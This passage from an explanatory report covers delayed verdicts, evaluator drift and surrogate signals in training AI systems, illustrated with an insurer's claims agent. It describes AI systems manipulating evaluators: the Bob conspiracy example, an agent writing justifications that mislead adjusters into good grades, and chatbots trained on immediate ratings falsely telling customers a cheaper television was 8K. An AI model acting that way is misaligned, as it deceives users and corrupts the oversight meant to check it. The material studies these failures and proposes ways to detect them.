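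*Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes an earlier study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, in which developers took between one day and more than 11 years to discover that a code change had introduced a defect. The median delays were mostly close to 90 days or below. If nobody reports a defect, a prediction model must eventually treat the change as clean, and Cabral and colleagues considered waiting 90 days a good compromise between reliable and recent labels.

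*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much delayed labels lower an image classifier's accuracy. At each step, the classifier labelled a new batch of 64 or 128 images and then trained on the correct labels of a batch from *d* steps earlier. On a stream of 39 million photos, where the task was to identify the place, accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. The first 10 steps of delay caused about half of this loss. On photos of landmarks, a delay of 10 steps lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and a delay of 100 steps lowered it by only 1.5 more.

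In both streams the loss is steepest at the start, as in the formula, but Csaba and colleagues mention another possible cause. Images of the same category tend to arrive in bursts, so a classifier with immediate labels can score well by repeating recent answers without relying on the image. Delaying the labels removes this shortcut, which may explain part of the early loss.

The largest losses came on a stream of old yearbook portraits: 5 points for a delay of 10 steps, 20.5 for 50 steps, and 34 for 100 steps (about a third of the stream). Men's appearance changed markedly in the 1970s. The classifier's accuracy dipped briefly and recovered when labels were immediate, but when they were late, it kept learning from old-style portraits long after the style had changed.

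Extra computing power recovered only part of the losses. Csaba and colleagues also tried 12 methods that learn from new images before their labels arrive, for example by training on the classifier's own guesses. On three of the four streams, none did better than waiting for the late labels. On the yearbook portraits, the best method gained about two points.

A method that takes less compute worked better on some streams. For each new image, the classifier predicts a category, searches its memory for similar labelled images in that category, and trains on those instead of the latest labelled batch. At a delay of 100 steps, this recovered 87% of the lost accuracy on landmarks and 16% on the place-guessing task, but none on the yearbook portraits.

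This pattern makes sense if the method corrects only for changes in the cases. Landmarks look much the same from year to year, so old labels are still right and the classifier only has to pick the relevant ones. But nothing in the memory resembled the new fashions. For the insurer, the method would help when floods return after a dry year, since the panel has ruled on floods before. It would do harm after the panel changes its standard, because the old back-injury claims that most resemble today's are the ones the panel would now judge differently.

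In *Stable Region Enhanced Online Learning Method for Intermediate Verification Latency*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) try to identify which old labels are still safe to use. They compare the average position of a group of similar cases in two periods, and treat the group as unstable if the average has moved by more than chance would explain. The test needs no labels, so the insurer could run it today on today's claims. The method improved accuracy by 0.59% to 2.29%, depending on the underlying model. But because the test uses only the cases themselves, it would miss fraudsters who closely copy honest claim forms, since their claims wouldn't move the average.

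### Evaluators who change their minds

The insurer's panel changed its standard by adopting a rule, so the minutes record the date of the change. People's judgments also shift without any announcement. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants saw eight features of two hypothetical kidney patients, such as years on the waiting list and number of children, and chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart, with 60 comparisons in each.

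Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and they did so least often when nearly all the features favoured one patient.

This figure mixes slips with real changes of mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that it reflects more than random noise. Some of their evidence is weak: people were less consistent on comparisons they found difficult, but people also slip more often on difficult questions. Their better evidence comes from statistical models they fitted to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, with a clear but small correlation of −0.12.

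They then trained a small neural network on one session of a person's answers and tested it on that person's later answers. For networks trained on the first session, the fitted error rate started at about 14% for the 147 steadiest participants and 24% for the 153 least steady. In both groups, the error rate rose with the logarithm of the number of questions since training, about twice as fast among the least steady. In that group, the rise was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

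All this happened within about eight days, so the study doesn't show how much a panel would drift in 180 days. Its participants were also members of the public judging invented patients. Professional adjusters with a written rulebook are probably steadier, as long as the rulebook doesn't change.

**Separating change from noise.** The insurer could use the same design on its panel. It would mix old files into the panel's normal work, some of them twice in the same week and others two months apart. Let *w* be the share of files that get different rulings within a week, and *b* the share that get different rulings two months apart. If the panel has really changed its view on a share *c* of files and slips as often as before, then

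$$b = (1-c)\,w + c\,(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{b-w}{1-2w}$$

For example, if *w* is 10% and *b* is 18%, the panel has changed its mind on 10% of files. The direction of the changes is also informative, because slips alone turn "right" into "wrong" about as often as the reverse. Suppose 200 files return after two months and 36 get a different ruling, 30 harsher and 6 milder. Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries, so the panel has almost certainly become stricter.

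The files have to contain the same evidence they did the first time. If a file now mentions that the claimant was later convicted of fraud, the insurer is also measuring the effect of that new information.

Repeated cases can show that a view has changed, but not why. In the kidney study, the people with the most consistent answers relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone whether these people were tired or had worked out what mattered to them, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

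An evaluator's standard can shift within minutes. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who scored an agent continuously for five or ten minutes while it learned a simple game. The same person gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen think that people first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to succeed, although inattention could also explain their plots. To correct for this, they compare only scores given within the same five seconds, and record only which behaviour scored higher.

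An insurer could similarly ask its panel which of two claims reviewed at the same meeting the agent handled worse. The answer stays the same if the panel has become stricter about everything, but it can change if the panel has started to require medical reports, so the comparison doesn't protect against that kind of drift.

**Drift that all evaluators share.** Averaging over many evaluators removes their individual errors but not a change they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) discusses people who rate distressing material for long hours and may gradually come to prefer more comforting answers. If a fraction *f* of ratings comes from people in this state, which raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by *δ*, the average shifts by *fδ*. With *f* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, however many people rate.

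Training can amplify such a small shift. A reward model that fits the 53% exactly scores the comforting answer ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 higher. RLHF then multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. At *λ* = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the effect in RLHF data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to look for ratings that drift during a session, shifts concentrated on sensitive topics, and many raters changing at the same time. The hypothesis would lose support if ratings stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

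### Giving recent verdicts more weight

An obvious response to ageing verdicts is to trust recent ones more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for language models with a method called NS-DPO, which dates from 2024. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward model. DPO assumes that every answer *a* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*, and that people prefer the higher-scoring answer more often the larger the difference. Son and colleagues let the score depend on time:

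$$P(a \text{ preferred to } a' \text{ at time } t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big)$$

The function *σ* turns a difference into a probability, so that equal scores give 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. To estimate the scores at the present time *T*, the method minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,a_i',T)\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the answer that people preferred in comparison *i* and *γ* is a number below 1. With *γ* = 0.95, a comparison counts 8% as much as one made 50 steps later.

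Son and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama 2 with simulated drift. In one experiment, the source of the preference labels switched from one reward model to another at a set point in a sequence of 100 steps. When the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to the prompt, so that DPO might learn about the drift on its own, made no meaningful difference.

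The method relies on fresh labels. In these experiments, comparisons were available right up to the step before the test, and the mathematical guarantee requires a minimum number at every step. The insurer's newest ruling is 180 days old. With *t* in days, each weight then contains the same factor, because

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1} = \gamma^{\,179} \times \gamma^{\,(T-180)-t}$$

Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change which scores fit best, so NS-DPO gives the same result it would have given on day *T* − 180 if verdicts had been immediate. At best, the insurer gets an accurate estimate of what was right half a year ago.

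The staleness formula puts a number on this limit. If the right answer flips once a year on average, the weighted share of verdicts that still hold is as follows:

| Rulings used | No delay | 180-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Last two years, equal weight | 62% | 55% |
| All, weight falling 1% per day of age | 82% | 62% |
| Newest day only | 100% | 69% |

Faster down-weighting raises the share, but never above 69% when there is a delay. Faster down-weighting also leaves the insurer with fewer rulings to learn from. In 2020, Claire Vernade and co-authors concluded more generally that learning becomes impossible when the world changes about as fast as verdicts arrive, unless earlier signals are available.

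A change of standard is easier to handle than a change in the facts. The panel can rule again on January's back-injury files under August's rule without waiting another 180 days, because the evidence is already in the files. The insurer needs only to record which rule each ruling followed, so that it knows which files to reopen.

Down-weighting older labels can also go wrong when labels are fresh, because an evaluator's latest view isn't always the best one. Keswani and colleagues consider such weighting appropriate for legitimate changes of view and recommend noise-resistant training for random ones. If the participants who used fewer features in later sessions did so because they were tired, NS-DPO would give the most weight to their worst answers.

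### Which standard should count

Re-judging old files raises the same question, because somebody has to decide that the August rule is better. There is a good case for using the standard that applied when the agent acted. The agent couldn't have followed a rule that didn't exist yet, so applying a later one is unfair if the judgment is meant to establish fault. The agent's later actions also can't influence the old standard. The case for the later standard is that people learn from experience. Perhaps the panel introduced the medical report because it had seen too many invented injuries. A similar problem arises in clinical trials when the definition of an outcome changes during a study.

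Fairness to the old model matters little in training, but even the newer standard may be out of date by the time the next model is in service. The insurer would ideally train version 5 on the standard that will apply from day 240 to day 300, which nobody knows yet. Son and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which treats present preferences as authoritative even though future users will get a model fitted to past ones.

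There is a harder difficulty if the system itself can change the evaluators. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the evaluator by a state *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and let the score $R_\theta$ of an action depend on it. The system's actions can change *θ*. For a series of *H* actions, three natural training goals are then

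$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}, \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}, \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}$$

They score every action by the evaluator's initial standard, by the standard at the time of each action, and by the final standard.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories, to compare these goals. Bob would rate the first such recommendation at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each later one at +100.

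- Under the standard of the time of action, the system accepts the first −100 to collect the later gains, provided it plans more than two steps ahead.
- Under the final standard, a single step is enough, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion in retrospect.
- The initial standard protects Bob if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever changes his mind.

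Serving a person's initial standard can also make them unhappy. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet. A system that serves this ambition keeps encouraging him long after he has become one and found that he dislikes it.

A late verdict reflects something close to the evaluator's final standard. According to Carroll and colleagues, the same is true of ordinary RLHF, because people compare a model's answers after reading them, and the answers can flatter or mislead them. A delay of months leaves more room for influence. Suppose the insurer's agent writes a short justification for each decision, which the panel reads along with the file. After six months of reading confident reasons for refusing back-injury claims, the adjusters may come to find such refusals normal. The agent doesn't need to plan this, because training strengthens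 whatever kind of justification went with favourable rulings, whether it informed the panel or wore down its resistance.

Shortening the period over which the system collects rewards rules out influence that takes longer than that period to increase reward. But some harmful influence, such as clickbait, increases reward immediately. A system that counted rewards over a longer period would avoid it because disappointed users come back less often.

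Carroll and colleagues also examine the goal of meeting the standards people would have developed without the system. The insurer could approximate these standards with a second panel that never sees the agent's justifications. If the two panels agreed at first but disagree after six months, the justifications are a likely cause. However, under this goal the agent also gets no credit for good influence. An agent that pointed out a real inconsistency in the first panel's rules would move that panel away from the second, just as a manipulative agent would.

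The most cautious goal accepts a policy only if every standard the evaluator could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. For the insurer, doing nothing could mean passing a claim to a human adjuster. The agent would then decide only the claims where both the July rule and the August rule favour its decision over a referral. This works if the two rules disagree about only a few back injuries. But in several of the examples Carroll and colleagues analyse, the standards conflict so much that only doing nothing passes. They compare eight goals and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They doubt that a single correct answer exists.

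## Early signals and simulated outcomes in place of the verdict

When the world changes about as fast as verdicts arrive, verdicts alone are too old to learn from. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) gives an algorithm that can still learn if it also gets an early signal whose relation to the final result stays the same while other things change.

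Their example is a system that recommends books. A book's popularity can change within days, and so can the share of users who download it. But someone who has downloaded a book may be about as likely to read it in May as in January. If the system has learned from old data how likely a download is to lead to reading, it can use today's downloads to evaluate today's recommendations.

The insurer could get an early signal by having an adjuster spend ten minutes on each decision the next day and grade it "sound", "doubtful" or "wrong". The panel still rules after 180 days. Suppose the grades and rulings are related like this:

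| Grade | Share the panel later rules wrong | Rule A | Rule B | Rule A after the fraudsters find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| Doubtful | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong | 80% | 2% | 4% | 6% |

The last three columns show how often each rule's decisions get each grade. Multiplying by the second column and adding up gives the expected error rate:

$$\rho_t(a) = \sum_s p_t(s \mid a)\,\theta_s$$

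Here $p_t(s \mid a)$ is the share of decisions under rule *a* that get grade *s* at time *t*, and $\theta_s$ is the share of decisions with that grade that the panel judges wrong. The formula gives an error rate of 10% for rule A and 15% for rule B. Once fraudsters learn to exploit rule A, its error rate rises to 20% and rule B becomes the better choice. If the agent is using rule A for all 100 claims a day, about 36 now get a bad grade instead of 12, so the insurer can see the change within a day or two.

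The algorithm estimates the two parts of the formula from different data:

1. For each rule, it counts the grades in a recent window and ignores older ones, because $p_t$ changes.
2. For each grade, it averages all the verdicts received so far, however old, because $\theta$ stays the same.
3. Like UCB, it makes a generous allowance for uncertainty in both estimates and uses the rule that then looks best.

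The delay can cause extra errors after every change if a learner ignores the signals, but with this algorithm it does so only once, while the algorithm learns what the signals mean. Suppose the insurer's conditions change every 180 days for ten years, during which the agent decides 365,000 claims. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theoretical bound is about 80,000 extra errors if the agent uses the grades. Without them, the worst-case loss is of the same order as the 365,000 decisions.

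Vernade and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations of 8,000 rounds with three changes, three signals and delays of up to 1,000 rounds. It clearly beat the standard algorithms that ignore signals. At the longer delays, even a learner that was told exactly when each change happened but couldn't use the signals kept losing at a constant rate.

They also tested what happens when the model is partly false. In a share *α* of rounds, the signal was random and the reward depended directly on the action. With two actions, no delay and no changes, the algorithm still worked at *α* = 0.1. At *α* = 0.3 it failed if the direct effect was large enough to change which action was best, while an ordinary learner that ignored the signals still found the best action. So a misleading signal can be worse than none, at least when verdicts are prompt. With changes and a delay of 500 rounds, the algorithm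 still did better than the alternatives at low levels of *α*, but at *α* = 0.5 none of the algorithms solved the problem.

### How many signals, and how stable

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when early signals help in the worst case. They again measure regret against the best single rule over the whole period. With *S* possible signals, the regret over a long enough period is, up to logarithmic factors:

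| Relation between signal and final loss | Regret |
|---|---|
| May change in any way | $\sqrt{(K+d)\,T}$ |
| Random but stable | $\sqrt{(K+\min\{S,d\})\,T}$ |

The first line is the regret without any signals. Signals can't help in that case. For example, if rule A always produces one signal and rule B always produces another, the agent learns from the signal only which rule it used, which it already knew. The second line is lower only if there are fewer signals than rounds of delay. The relation between actions and signals doesn't have to be stable, so the fraudsters' discovery of rule A is not a problem as long as "doubtful" keeps its meaning.

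Their algorithm adds a short step to any learner designed for delayed feedback. If the algorithm already has at least *d* verdicts on cases with the same signal, it immediately gives the learner the average of those verdicts, slightly adjusted for uncertainty. Otherwise it waits for the real verdict. With a fixed delay, it waits in at most about 2*Sd* rounds, however long the agent works.

The number of signals matters because the learner must find out what each one means. Three grades are easy to learn, but if the adjuster wrote free-text comments, nearly every comment would be unique, so the insurer would have no earlier cases to average. In one simulation with 14 signals and a delay of only 4 rounds, the learner that used signals did worse than one that ignored them. Esposito and colleagues therefore also offer a version that begins without signals and starts using them only when the accumulated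 delay is large enough to justify it.

While the learner is finding out what the signals mean, it can make on the order of $d\sqrt{S}$ extra errors, which is 31,000 for the insurer. In the worst case, the grades therefore start to help only after about *S* × *d* = 54,000 decisions, or 540 days. Over ten years, they lower the guaranteed limit on extra errors from about 81,000 to 33,000.

### Surrogates in statistics

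Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. They often use a surrogate, an early measurement that replaces the slow one, such as tumour size instead of survival. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined the requirement for a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

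The central condition is now known as the Prentice criterion. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

*W* is the treatment, *Y* the final outcome, *S* the surrogate and *X* whatever was known beforehand. This condition is much stronger than a correlation between *S* and *Y*, because it requires the whole effect of the treatment to show up in the surrogate. Vernade and colleagues make the same assumption when they let the final reward depend on the signal alone.

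Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one number. They use older data, in which both the surrogates and the final outcome are known, to predict the outcome:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. In a new randomised experiment whose final outcomes are still years away, the estimated effect is the difference in the average index between the two groups:

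$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0]$$

For the insurer, the index of a "doubtful" decision is 40%, and the estimated difference between rules B and A is 15% − 10% = 5 points. This equals the true difference under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Chance decides which claims go to which rule, or at least nothing does that the insurer hasn't recorded.
- **Surrogacy.** Among claims with the same grade and the same recorded facts, the rule makes no difference to the panel's ruling.
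- **Comparability.** A grade means the same in the new cases as in the old ones.

If 8% of rule B's "sound" decisions are wrong instead of 5%, surrogacy fails. Since 76% of rule B's decisions get that grade, the index then understates rule B's error rate by 0.76 × 3 = 2.3 percentage points. The insurer can't detect this from the grades. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications while the new cases lack final outcomes.

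Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme of the 1980s for which nine years of results existed. In Riverside County, 4,405 welfare recipients were in the programme and 1,040 were in a control group. The programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, without using information on who had received training.

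With the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, the index estimated the effect at 6.1 points. Assuming that the effect of the first six quarters would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the early gains faded. The index was far off when it used too little data, giving 1.1 points with one quarter and 4.2 with three, and a direct test showed that surrogacy failed with so few quarters. The task was somewhat easier than predicting a verdict, since the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average that the index was predicting.

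Online companies routinely make such predictions because they run thousands of short experiments but care about long-term results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with the effects measured after 63 days in 200 experiments at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching, or 65% by another count.

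*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They agreed that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-term ones. The exceptions were mostly in a few areas, including changes to how a platform measures the quality of content. When Facebook stopped using several measures of quality for a random group of users, most indicators of activity were higher after a month, but after two years the group was less active than other users. The biggest early effect came from switching off the measures against clickbait and against pages made mainly to show advertisements.

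### A surrogate that failed

Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are the classic example of the danger of relying on surrogates. According to the NIH, the US medical research agency, a large body of research in the 1980s showed that survivors with many extra beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths too.

*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested this directly. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure. Researchers then randomly assigned patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the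 drugs died from this cause, against 16 on placebo.

The count of extra beats was not a valid surrogate for survival. If extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, suppressing them would have had no effect on survival. That could explain a lack of benefit, but not the additional deaths. The drugs must have affected survival in a way the count didn't capture, and according to the 1991 report, the mechanism was unknown.

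The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and other non-fatal problems. An index combining these early signals would probably have missed the harm too, so only counting deaths could establish it.

### What training does to the relation

Training a model on a surrogate carries a greater risk of misleading measurements than testing the heart drugs did. The drugs weren't designed to fool the measurements, but training reinforces whatever raises the surrogate, whether or not it improves the final result.

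Suppose the insurer trains its agent to get good grades from the adjuster, who reads the agent's justification along with the file. The agent now uses rule A and gets 10% of decisions wrong. If it learns to write justifications so convincing that every decision is graded "sound", the predicted error rate falls to 5%, but the true rate is still 10%. If it then switches to rule B and keeps writing convincing justifications, the prediction stays at 5% while the true rate rises to 15%. Training on the grades does not discourage the switch, because every decision is still graded "sound".

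Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. People who click on informative advertisements are more likely to buy, so clicks can be a reasonable surrogate for purchases. Clickbait raises clicks without making anyone interested in the product. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the bias because clickbait doesn't raise that time as easily. For the insurer, a second signal could be a phone call to the garage or doctor who issued the invoice. But training a model on both signals will favor any behavior that raises both.

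A hidden common cause can have the same effect without any persuasion. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even if the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate, because an unrecorded factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, honest claimants may tend to send complete paperwork, which earns good grades. An agent trained on the grades could learn to help every claimant complete the paperwork, which would raise the grades without making the claimants more honest.

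The bandit guarantees don't cover this problem because they assume that the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions and that each signal means the same thing whichever action produced it. A language model can invent new ways to produce a signal, so a signal such as "sound" may mean something different for each version of the model.

### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

Ordinary RLHF relies on a surrogate of this kind, the evaluator's opinion at the end of a conversation. If a chatbot advises someone on a purchase, the advice is good or bad depending on what happens after the purchase, so the evaluator has to predict that. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare the two values that an evaluator could report:

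$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

*U*(*s*) is how good the situation *s* really is for the user. In the first value, *s* comes from the evaluator's belief *b*, which depends on their state of mind *z* after the conversation. In the second, *s* comes from a model *P* of the world that the conversation doesn't influence. A chatbot can raise the first value by giving better advice or, often more easily, by making the evaluator more optimistic.

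In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Two models have it, at $1,860 and $1,438. A third costs $1,010, and its listing doesn't include the resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that the cheapest one is 8K, and the customer chooses it. At the end of the conversation, the customer seems to have got 8K for $428 less than the cheapest television that really has it. A customer rating the conversation at that point would give an honest chatbot a lower score.

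Liang and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which changes when the evaluator gives the rating:

1. The user talks to the chatbot and decides what to do.
2. A second model simulates what happens next, for example whether the purchased television has the required resolution.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the conversation.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings in the usual way.

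In the main experiments, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and chose the better one, and 10,000 of these comparisons were the training data. The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, both small and old by 2026 standards. The chatbots had a table of three products with prices and features, and customers had to ask them for this information.

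Liang and colleagues scored each purchase objectively. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. With one common training method, Llama 2 7B gave these results:

| Training feedback | Customer rating (−1 to 1) | Actual benefit (−1 to 1) |
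|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings produced almost perfect ratings and mostly bad purchases. As training went on, the ratings rose while the actual benefit fell.

The experiment with human users involved 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used each version of Llama 3 8B. Participants questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

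| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who looked only at these would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings also did not correlate significantly with the actual benefit.

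These results are strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, but the setting was simple. Participants bought imaginary products, received answers written in advance, and learned the outcome within minutes. They also only tested the models, and the training feedback came from Llama. In a separate check, Llama's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of about 75%.

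A simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees *N* steps of the future, the possible error from later steps shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^N$, where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With daily steps and *γ* = 0.99, a 30-day simulation leaves 74% of the possible error and a 180-day one leaves 16%. If a refused claim leads to a disability in the sixth month, a one-month simulation won't show it.

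### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate. Its mistakes are independent of what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. They tested this by having Llama 2 7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. The actual benefit was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

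This test shows that a weaker simulator can work when the task is easy. In the shop, it mostly had to check whether a listed product had a listed feature. An insurer's simulator would have to predict whether an injury will heal or whether a claimant is committing fraud, and its mistakes could follow a pattern.

Random mistakes by the simulator do limited damage. If it reverses 10% of outcomes regardless of the decision, two policies with true error rates of 10% and 15% appear to have error rates of 18% and 22%. The gap is smaller, but the better policy still looks better.

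A simulator's systematic mistakes can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a lenient policy wrongly pays 10% of claims and a strict one wrongly refuses 15%. The simulator detects 90% of the wrongful payments, because fraud is well documented in its training data, but only 20% of the wrongful refusals, because few refused claimants were followed up. The lenient policy then appears to make 9% errors and the strict one 3%. Training would favour the strict policy even though the agent had deceived nobody. The agent can't change the simulator's mistakes, but it can learn to take actions that the simulator rates too highly.

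The independence can also fail. If the simulator reads the agent's summary of a claim instead of the original documents, a misleading summary will produce a favourable simulation. If the agent simulates its own outcomes and wrongly believes that most back injuries heal without treatment, its simulations will show them healing.

Simulated outcomes add no new information about the world either. A simulator built from cases up to January has no data on the fraudsters who appeared in May, so it needs the same checks as any other surrogate. Showing outcomes to evaluators can also add outcome bias, which the next section covers.

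### A procedure for the insurer

The insurer can act on early grades now and use the panel's late rulings to check them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a similar check for policies meant to raise revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the true 18-month revenue. But policies trained directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. This suggests the insurer should convert its grades into predicted rulings before using them.

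1. **Protect the signal.** The adjuster grades each decision from the original documents, without seeing the agent's justification. The insurer stores the grade, the model version and the date.
2. **Learn what the grades mean.** Between days 180 and 240, the panel rules on 6,000 decisions by version 1. If that version used rule A, about 5,280 of them have the grade "sound", 600 "doubtful" and 120 "wrong". This is enough to estimate the error rate for "sound" to within about 0.6 points and for "wrong" to within about 7.
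3. **Act on the predictions.** If rule A's predicted error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, the insurer switches to rule B within days. It can also use the predicted rulings as provisional scores in training. (How to combine these with the late rulings in an update is a question for a later section.)
4. **Keep a comparison group.** From day 240, version 5 decides 90 claims a day and version 1 continues to decide 10, chosen at random.
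5. **Check each version.** When the panel's rulings arrive, the insurer compares the predicted and actual error rates for each grade, separately for the two versions.

The comparison group helps find the cause of a mismatch. Suppose the panel finds that 8% of "sound" decisions are wrong, instead of the predicted 5%. If this is true of both versions, the claims, the adjuster or the panel has probably changed, and the insurer can update the error rate for that grade. If it is true only of version 5, training has probably taught the agent to earn good grades for bad decisions. Over 60 days of rulings, there is less than a 0.5% chance that luck alone would produce a gap this large.

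In the second case, updating the number isn't enough, because the next version would train on the same grades and could exploit them further. The insurer would have to find out what misled the adjuster and change how the grading works.

The check comes late because the first rulings on version 5 arrive on day 420, when version 8 enters service. By then the insurer has trained four versions on grades whose meaning may have changed. It can limit the damage by keeping each new version close to the last one the panel has checked. It can also have panel members thoroughly investigate 20 "sound" decisions every week. They would quickly find forged invoices and misread clauses, but not injuries that take months to worsen.

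## How knowing the outcome changes the judgment

By the time the insurer's panel rules, its members may know that a court has convicted the claimant of fraud. That knowledge can distort the ruling in two ways.

Hindsight bias changes how likely the outcome seems to have been. Suppose 5% of claims like this one are fraudulent. A panel member who has heard about the conviction may feel that the file pointed to a 30% risk. Outcome bias changes the rating of the decision. Another panel member may accept that the risk was 5% and still rate the payment lower because the money went to a fraudster. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) separates the two biases in the same way. Showing the panel the true fraud rate might help the first member, but not the second.

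### Hindsight bias in experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same, but their text ended with a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. That sentence was false for three of the four groups.

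Students who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind. In all of them, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than students who had not been told, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the text, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this sentence 5.8 for relevance on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1.

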